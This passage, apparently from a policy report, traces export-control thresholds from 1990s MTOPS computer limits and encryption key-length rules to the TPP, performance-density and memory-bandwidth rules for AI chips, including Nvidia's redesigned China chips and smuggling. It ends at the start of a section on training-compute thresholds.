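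Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some problems are also hard to divide among machines that exchange data slowly. A cluster of 70,000 MTOPS was therefore not a full substitute for a supercomputer with the same rating. But a weapons laboratory with skilled staff and plenty of time could tolerate much of this inconvenience, and China and India both had the expertise.

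Counting networked machines in the MTOPS total would not have solved this, because an export official sees one shipment of desktops at a time and can't tell whether the buyer will link them. A chemical inspector, by contrast, can add up the tanks on a site.

### Congress requires notice and reasons

The Russian and Chinese sales led Congress to take back some control. The November 1997 law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

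The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers at the new level, all potential military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect US national security. Foreign supply bears on how low the limit can usefully be set, while military uses bear on how high it can safely be set.

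Desktops at the time became roughly a fifth faster during a 180-day wait, so a threshold that matched the market when the president proposed it was out of date when it took effect. The wait also made the notice level lag behind the licence level. From October 2000 to February 2001, an exporter could send a computer of 20,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 without a licence but still had to give notice, because the notice level remained at 12,500. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

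By January 2002, the Commerce Department also had a backlog of about 700 delivery checks in China, some for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

In August 2000 President Clinton sent Congress a report justifying the increase to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found the report inadequate. The 1998 study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report covered 22 of them. It did not assess how US security would be affected if Russia or China could run any of these applications. It discussed clusters but did not mention that they had already passed the new limit.

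According to GAO, manufacturers also expected to sell a four-processor computer of about 24,000 MTOPS that autumn and an eight-processor one of 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001, so officials set the limit slightly above the second, at 28,000. They based it on a six-month forecast of the floor, apparently without considering the ceiling.

The Defense Department replied that its examples were only illustrations, because military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous". GAO was right that the law required more. A full report would not have made a lower limit enforceable, but the administration would have had to state in it that computers too widely available to control were already powerful enough for many military uses. Clinton came close to saying this in January 2001. He said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but he kept them because the 1997 law required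 it.

### Lost sales and lost time

Computer makers argued that the controls gave business to foreign competitors. A Sun Microsystems executive told Congress that its products had an average life of 18 months, so a long licence review could use up much of a product's time on the market. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, estimated losses of $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs from the controls that remained after the 1993 changes. Industry also argued that export earnings paid for the research that kept American technology ahead, including the technology the US military bought.

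Security critics answered that losing a few sales was acceptable. They pointed out that only the United States and Japan made supercomputers, so China could not have bought equivalent machines elsewhere. They also thought the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged the United States to refuse such exports even when another country would supply the machines.

Industry and its critics both cited Cray's failed sale of a supercomputer to India. Cray asked for permission to export the machine in 1990, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after India developed its own. Industry pointed to the lost customer and the new competitor. Its critics argued that any weapons work that needed the machine had been delayed by several years, and that India had to build one because it could not buy one. The critics' reading seems at least as good, although nobody has shown that the delay slowed a weapons programme.

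The commercial stakes in China were modest. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components there, about 3 percent of its worldwide total. Licence applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China came to $35 million that financial year, a small figure partly because the limit was already 190,000 MTOPS and the rules covered little. The military benefit is harder to judge. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes a fast computer and data from real tests, which Russia and China have but most countries don't.

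### Replacing the measure

By 2000 officials and industry agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data reached the processor from memory. Experts at a 1997 meeting had found that delivered performance differed from the calculated rating by a factor of two.

GAO collected a dozen ideas for improving or replacing the system. Regulators could base the limit on the number of processors, so that the permitted speed would rise automatically as chips improved, but there was no agreed definition of a processor. They could use a standard speed test, but results would vary with the operating system and designers could tune machines to the test. They could also require a licence for any computer fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 fastest, which would update the limit automatically twice a year.

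The Defense Department had already refused automatic indexing in 1999. A US official objected to one version, based on sales, because it had no connection to national security. The same objection applies to any market index, because it keeps the limit above the performance of widely available computers without requiring anyone to check whether the limit is still low enough to protect national security. The Center for Strategic and International Studies concluded in 2001 that no measure would work, so the controls should end.

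Governments chose a new formula instead. The Wassenaar members agreed in December 2005 to use *adjusted peak performance* (APP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) put it into US rules that April. For a computer with *n* processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate for additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. W is a weight, which is 0.9 for a *vector processor* (one that applies a single instruction to a whole list of numbers) and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in *weighted teraflops* (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

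A computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence, because 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. One with vector processors could reach only about 0.83 trillion. MTOPS had made little distinction between the two kinds, although vector machines were specialised products that performed better on some important problems and whose sale governments could still control. The Bureau described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation of how ordinary machines compared with vector ones across a range of applications.

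MTOPS had also counted short-word operations, which cheap chips used for sound and video. This overstated the chips' power for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two. Counting only 64-bit arithmetic fixed this and simplified the calculation.

The new measure loosened the controls as well as redirecting them. The old limit of 190,000 MTOPS was 0.19 trillion theoretical operations per second. The two units do not convert exactly, but the new limit of 0.75 WT was probably several times higher for vector machines and more than ten times higher for ordinary ones. The Bureau chose that limit partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

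In the Stanford test's terms, the change to APP reopened a gap between floor and ceiling by applying mainly to a class of machine that mass-market products had not yet matched. It helped only for military uses that needed that class. APP still excluded processors linked by a local area network, so a cluster of ordinary computers remained outside the calculation, however large.

Officials converted some old limits to the new measure without reconsidering them. Since at least 1994 the United States had controlled computers of 6 MTOPS or more for countries such as Iran and Syria. To convert this limit in 2006, officials found a chip with about that rating, the Intel 386 of the 1980s, calculated its APP and rounded up to 0.00001 WT. Almost any working computer exceeded the new limit, so it amounted to a ban.

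The new formula also gave a rating of zero to any processor that could not handle 64-bit floating-point numbers. This suited the scientific simulations that worried governments in 2006, but AI chips later did most of their calculations on shorter numbers, which APP does not count.

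## Cryptographic key-length limits and their collapse

Governments restricted fast computers partly because those machines can break codes. In the 1990s the United States also limited the strength of the encryption that its companies could sell abroad. It measured that strength mainly by key length.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right *key* can read it. A key is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1, and every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. It therefore also doubles the work for an attacker who knows no shortcut and has to try keys until one produces readable text. The last column below assumes 88 billion keys a second, the speed of a code-breaking machine built in 1998.

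| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies an attacker's work by 65,536 but takes the user almost no extra effort. A chemical plant, by contrast, has to buy and store more of a chemical to cross a threshold.

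### Forty bits by negotiation

US law classed encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed its own State Department licence. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) dates the 40-bit limit to a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. The missile payload limit was at least based on one specialist's estimate, but the council could find no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

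The detailed conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter, so officials could change them without inviting public comment. The software had to prevent users from altering the encryption. Officials also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but were designed to let customers add their own. Banking products could use keys of any length, because the government wanted the world's financial system to be secure.

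Companies designed their products to stay just within the limit, as missile makers had. In 1992, for example, IBM developed a way to reduce the effective strength of a 56-bit key to 40 bits.

Many critics reasoned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would approve only encryption it could easily break, so anything exportable had to be inadequate. The National Research Council replied that, by this logic, no agreement on a limit would ever be possible. The critics had a point, though, because a limit could satisfy everyone only at a length that the NSA could break and criminals could not, and that length keeps rising. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an attacker with a constant budget can break keys one bit longer every 18 months. According to Tech Monitor, the council advised making 56-bit products easily exportable and raising the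 threshold periodically.

### Breaking keys in public

Exportable 40-bit encryption lasted about three years before it was publicly broken. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, recovered a fictitious customer's details from an encrypted order to Netscape's online shop. He searched for the key using computers that many people had access to, and concluded that exportable encryption could not resist amateurs.

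The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, remained unbroken a little longer. In January 1997, RSA Data Security, an encryption company, began offering prizes for breaking it.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | One $83,000 graphics computer, run by a student | 8 days |
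| 1997 | 56-bit DES | A team led by Rocke Verser | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers' computers, linked over the internet | 41 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built the 1998 DES-cracking machine. According to EFF, US officials had claimed that decrypting one DES message would take months on networks of computers costing millions of dollars. The machine found the key somewhat earlier than average, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gives its average time as 4.5 days. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie thought the machine mattered more than the earlier volunteer efforts, because nobody can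 conceal a vast internet collaboration or, therefore, use one against real secrets.

The last test searched 245 billion keys a second (EFF, 1999). Less than three weeks earlier, the US government had issued a rule that let companies export 56-bit products worldwide but still restricted stronger encryption outside favoured sectors such as banking.

### The government's case

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* argued that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans, and that its spread would deny the government information vital to national security. The White House (1996) accepted that encryption also had legitimate and growing uses in protecting privacy, and that the encryption market mattered to the American economy.

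Intelligence officials did not expect to hold back strong encryption indefinitely. The National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay its spread and to show the government what companies were developing, since every exporter had to bring its product to officials. It thought the controls had caused some delay. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose products. But major powers made their own encryption, which US export rules could not restrict.

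Industry replied that foreign encryption products were already widely available. A 1997 survey found 656 of them from 29 countries. The Bureau countered that American products were generally better and that foreign competitors did not seriously threaten their lead. When the National Research Council reviewed brochures and manuals for foreign products, it found elementary mistakes, such as single-character keys, but it had no reason to think that comparable American security products were better on average.

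President Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) determined that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the supporting facts were too secret for public disclosure or judicial review. The evidence may have been good, but outsiders could not test it. The order moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control but exempted it from the usual legal provisions on foreign availability. For computers, by contrast, Congress soon required a report on foreign supply before the president could raise the limit.

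Vice President Gore announced on 1 October 1996 that companies could export products with longer, 56-bit keys for two years if they submitted a plan to develop *key recovery*, a way for an authorised third party to obtain a user's key. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. Key length hardly matters to officials who can get the key, so the administration was using the 56-bit offer to bargain for access through key recovery.

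### Books, courts and online shops

The rules covered software but generally not printed books. In 1997 the makers of PGP, an email encryption program, published its source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. EFF likewise published the design of its DES machine only as a book, because putting the same text on the internet might have been a crime.

The distinction was hard to defend in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence. He argued that source code is speech, and that making an author ask permission to publish it violates the First Amendment. Clinton's 1996 order said the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity", not for any information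 it conveyed. Both descriptions fit source code, because people can read it and computers can run it. A federal district court sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court, by two votes to one. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that decision to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed its rules before that panel could rule.

Online commerce probably did more to weaken the limits. The exemption for banks made sense when banks were the main buyers of encryption, but by 1996 the National Research Council expected shops, manufacturers and their customers to send payment details too. The government widened the exemption several times. In May 1997 it allowed home banking software with keys of any length, and in September 1998 it announced similar treatment for health organisations and online merchants in several dozen countries.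 Each exception was sensible, but together they left ordinary private messages among the main things still subject to the limit.

### From 56 bits to any length

The September 1998 announcement, two months after the EFF machine's success, also freed 56-bit products from the requirement for a key-recovery plan. That December the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on limits of their own. Until then, their list had covered encryption of any key length, but a general exemption let countries export mass-market software however strong it was. Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade's *Export Controls on Cryptographic Goods* (1998), a Canadian notice, sets out the new limits:

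| Type of product | Free of control up to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption, with one shared key | 56 bits |
| The same, in mass-market products | 64 bits |
| Public-key systems based on large numbers, such as RSA | 512 bits |
| Public-key systems based on elliptic curves | 112 bits |

The public-key figures are larger because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against those systems instead of trying every key. A 512-bit RSA key is therefore much weaker than a symmetric key of the same length.

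USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) presented the 64-bit limit as "closing a significant loophole". The German government's statement, reproduced in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), announced that controls had been relaxed and that key recovery would not be introduced. In IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), two internet standards bodies deplored the new limits. Each side had some basis for its account, because the Wassenaar agreement loosened controls on weak products while tightening them on strong mass-market software.

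The 64-bit limit was fragile from the start. It would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it, so a single government could end it. In the missile regime, by contrast, consensus is needed to change the existing limits, which protects them. Canada also planned a general permit for mass-market software of up to 128 bits, which would have made the new limit largely irrelevant to Canadian exporters.

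In January 2000, the US Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers after a technical review, except in embargoed countries and the seven that the US government listed as supporting terrorism. Companies could also export retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the Bureau. A company whose product had already been reviewed could lengthen its keys by certifying in a letter that it had changed nothing else.

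Officials had rarely refused licences under the old system. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) counts 1,749 licence applications in the 1999 financial year, of which officials denied 20 and returned 212 without action. The limits probably worked mainly by delaying exports and by leading companies to weaken their products before applying.

### Export keys that outlived the limits

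Many of those weakened products stayed in use. In the 1990s, the designers of the protocol that secures web connections included export-grade modes with 512-bit public keys to comply with US rules. Many server operators left these modes on long after the restrictions ended, to stay compatible with old software.

On 3 March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited a bug in several popular browsers to downgrade secure connections to export-grade RSA keys. According to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), a server used in an Australian state's online election still accepted such keys less than two weeks before the election.

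Logjam, published later that year, had a similar effect through a flaw in the protocol itself. Modern browsers did not request export-grade encryption, but an attacker could make them accept it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that Logjam affected 8.4 percent of secure websites among the million most popular domains and 3.4 percent of all web servers with browser-trusted certificates. The major browsers responded by rejecting short keys. Bhargavan said in a talk that obsolete cryptography can cause harm decades later.

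Raising the key-length limit in 2000 did not change the software already installed, which left ordinary web users at risk in 2015, including the Americans the limits had been meant to protect. A chemical threshold set too high is easier to correct, because regulators can lower it and plants can reduce their stocks.

### A 56-bit line that almost everything crosses

The 1998 key-length thresholds are still in US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* lists them as 56 bits for ordinary encryption, 512 for RSA and similar systems, and 112 for elliptic curves. Almost any modern product exceeds them.

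Exceptions have removed most of the consequences of exceeding the 56-bit limit. Mass-market products lost their 64-bit limit when the United States adopted a later Wassenaar change, and exporters can now send them to most destinations without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced a 30-day wait for less sensitive products with an online registration and an annual report. Under the Bureau's *License Exception ENC*, exporters can now classify many products themselves, although some still need a formal classification request. Free apps that anyone can download are generally outside the rules. Exceeding the 56-bit limit therefore mostly means paperwork, whereas the computer limit for Iran and Syria works as a ban because nearly every machine exceeds it.

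### Copies and defenders

Updating the limit sooner would have helped only partly, because a single program taken abroad could be copied perfectly without limit. The National Research Council noted that the countries US intelligence most wanted to monitor were also the most likely to pirate software. The number of exports was therefore a poor guide to who had strong encryption, and the same problem applies to trained AI models. The government could slow down companies that sold and supported software openly, but it had much less control over a determined buyer.

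The limit also left many Americans with weaker protection, though they could legally use encryption of any strength at home. Netscape offered only the exportable version of its browser for download, and more Americans used it than the stronger version sold in shops. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module, which domestic customers could replace but often would not. Raising the limit would have made these users safer but the intelligence agencies' work harder, because longer keys keep out governments as well as thieves. The same conflict is now arising over AI research into encryption. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that companies and independent experts oppose possible US controls on this research, arguing that they would hurt national security.

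## Limits on AI chips since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed another measure to restrict AI chips because the US computer formula of 2006 counts only 64-bit arithmetic and so badly underrates them. By October 2023 the general limit for computers was 70 weighted teraflops. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when the first AI chip limits appeared, performs at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a single A100 would rate below 18 even with the higher of the formula's two weights.

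### Two conditions, both required

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

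BIS later named the first measure *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest counts. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's processing performance was 4 percent above the threshold, and its link speed was exactly at the 600 GB/s threshold. BIS seems to have based both thresholds on this chip.

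The link-speed test had a reasonable basis. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle. But because the rule joined its conditions with *and*, a manufacturer could escape it by failing either one. Nvidia lowered the link speed. Its A800 was an A100 with links of 400 GB/s, and its H800 was a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400. Both kept the full TPP of the originals. (Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.)

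The 2022 rules also controlled parts for Chinese supercomputers, including many chips below the 4,800 line. They defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit figure. This aggregation rule was much better suited to clusters than the one for MTOPS, but it depended on what exporters knew about their customers. One company complained that a buyer could quietly expand a smaller installation later, as Chinese buyers had done in the 1990s. BIS replied that exporters need not collect statements from every computer user in China, but should look at all the information they had.

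### The repair of 2023

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test. The agency had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. The new rule covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. For less powerful chips, BIS added a second measure, *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

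| Control level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

For data-centre chips in the lower level, an exporter could notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence, and BIS could then require an application. Chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a version of its top graphics card with a TPP of about 4,700.

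BIS added density to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. If a designer divided an A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimetres. The density would still be 6.04, so all three would fall in the upper level. Dividing the A100 into four would avoid the controls, because each chip's TPP would be 1,248, below the lowest threshold in the table. The density test therefore doesn't prevent splitting, but it means a designer has to use more pieces. These need more connections between them, which add expense and reduce speed.

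A designer could also lower the density by making the chip bigger. BIS made this expensive by counting only the area built with modern transistors, so adding cheap silicon with older transistors would not lower the density.

The extra detail also led to mistakes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in the 2023 text, one of which had accidentally loosened controls on computers containing advanced chips for many destinations, including close allies.

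### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the new lines. It kept the H100's large piece of silicon, with an area of 814 square millimetres, but disabled much of it, which lowered both measures at once. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The first figure is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 TPP threshold, so the chip would have been controlled only if its density were at least 3.2. The table uses Nvidia's published or widely reported specifications.

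| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the 2022 lines? | Over the 2023 lines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

With the link-speed test gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the full link speed of 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 more *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory, than the H100 had. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, and the 2022 link-speed test expressly excluded connections to working memory.

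Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering questions. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read those weights about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could be faster for a single user, despite having only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, and it is far better for training. But models that reason at length before they answer have made generating answers a more important use of chips, so TPP has become a less complete measure of how useful a chip is to an AI developer.

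In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory as a separate part, but not of memory already packaged with a chip like the H20. The following April the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July it said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Throughout, officials changed how they treated the chip but left the published TPP and density thresholds the same, an approach also used for large drones.

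### Caps on whole countries

A limit on each chip does not restrict how many chips a buyer acquires. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, would have limited the total. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule exempted 18 close allies from the caps and kept the existing near-ban on sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries would each have received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

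The United States had probably last planned to limit a dangerous technology by country in this way in 1954, with Hafstad's weight cap on enriched uranium. Like that cap, the diffusion rule needed a forecast of ordinary demand, but the market for chips was growing much faster. The rule also exempted small orders from its country caps, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year. Someone with enough front companies could have exploited this exemption, as one commenter feared would happen with exempt amounts of botulinum toxin.

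The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, if their developers kept those weights private. Models weaker than the best openly published one were exempt, so more models would have automatically become exempt as open models improved. This exemption was sensible because restricting a model's export achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

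BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. The Trump administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Since the caps never took effect, nobody knows whether officials could have kept an accurate count.

### New numbers in January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with the US government taking 25 percent, according to the legal news site JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These chips still need a licence,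 and the new thresholds affect only how officials review the application.

Memory bandwidth finally became part of the test, but with a generous limit. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a data-centre company, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, which is 1 percent below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS names both chips in the rule. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier limits, but this time officials chose limits that existing chips would meet, much as they had set the computer limit in 2000 just above a forthcoming eight-processor machine.

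The rule does make it hard for a manufacturer to design another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limit. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that the rule covers only chips on sale in the United States as of 13 January 2026, so a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 would not qualify. Exporters must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, whereas the earlier rules relied on the manufacturer's claims about a chip's speed.

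The applicant must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of total shipments to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-ranking country over three years. The limit rises with shipments to US customers, without any new judgement about what China could do with the chips.

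BIS says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. A limit could instead aim to keep China below some dangerous level of computing power. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which BIS restricted in 2022, but Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. If only the American lead matters, a chip becomes safe to sell once Americans have a better one, even though it remains just as useful for any particular military purpose. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but this does not settle which aim the limit should serve.

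BIS could make the change quickly because the law exempts its export rules from the usual notice-and-comment process. The January rule took effect the day it was published, whereas raising the computer notice level in the late 1990s took at least 180 days.

### Smuggled and rented chips

These thresholds do not constrain buyers who ignore the law. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this a public reversal, since Huang and the company had long maintained that its most advanced chips were not reaching China illegally.

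One difficulty is that Nvidia usually sells chips not to the final user but to computer makers, which build them into machines for data centres and cloud companies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports Huang's account of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, although Huang had known since 2024 that the government was investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

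That may be true, but the controls again rely on the seller to investigate its customers, as they did when Russian weapons laboratories bought American supercomputers. The Senate's inquiry is continuing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000.

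Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on computers abroad. In 2023 BIS reported that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to make diversion harder, and asked for comments on how to address cloud services. At the 2026 hearing the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was still citing reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

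By then BIS had announced a remote-access rule (BIS, 2026) on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers. It is too recent to have produced results. Enforcing it will be harder than checking a chip's specifications, because the same chip in the same building can be legal or illegal depending on who is using it at the time.

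### Whether the limits slowed China

Supporters of the controls say that they have kept China short of the computing power it needs for advanced AI, including military AI. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. He has a commercial interest in looser controls, as computer makers did in the 1990s. Critics also commonly argue that the controls give Chinese chip makers a protected home market.

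The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the best-known evidence against the controls, but it mainly shows how much the 2022 rule let through. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which came out in December 2024 and rivalled leading American models, on just 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved over the slower links. The H800 was legal to export until late 2023, so DeepSeek's results reveal little about what China could have done under a limit without that gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

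China's own chips have improved. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that links 384 of its Ascend processors. By published estimates, it could do more arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time but used about four times as much electricity. Clusters posed the same problem in the 1990s, at a much lower price. China was limited more by how many chips it could make than by their design. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If the central estimate for smuggling is about right, nearly as many were imported illegally in 2024.

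The smuggling and renting are evidence that the limits constrain Chinese companies. These companies would not take legal risks for American chips, or run their work in Malaysia, if they could buy enough good chips at home. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many months the controls have delayed Chinese AI, because that would require knowing how fast it would have advanced without them.

It is just as hard to show that the controls created China's chip industry. Beijing was subsidising chip makers long before 2022, though losing access to Nvidia's best products surely gave Chinese customers more reason to try Huawei's. The H20 provides a partial test, because when Washington allowed sales again in summer 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. A government willing to turn away American chips to help its own manufacturers will probably keep supporting them whether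 or not the United States relaxes its limits.

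## Training compute thresholds in AI law

Export controls on chips limit the hardware a buyer can get. Laws on AI models apply instead to *training compute*, the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of the hardware. Developers have to estimate this total because no meter records it.

### Estimating the total

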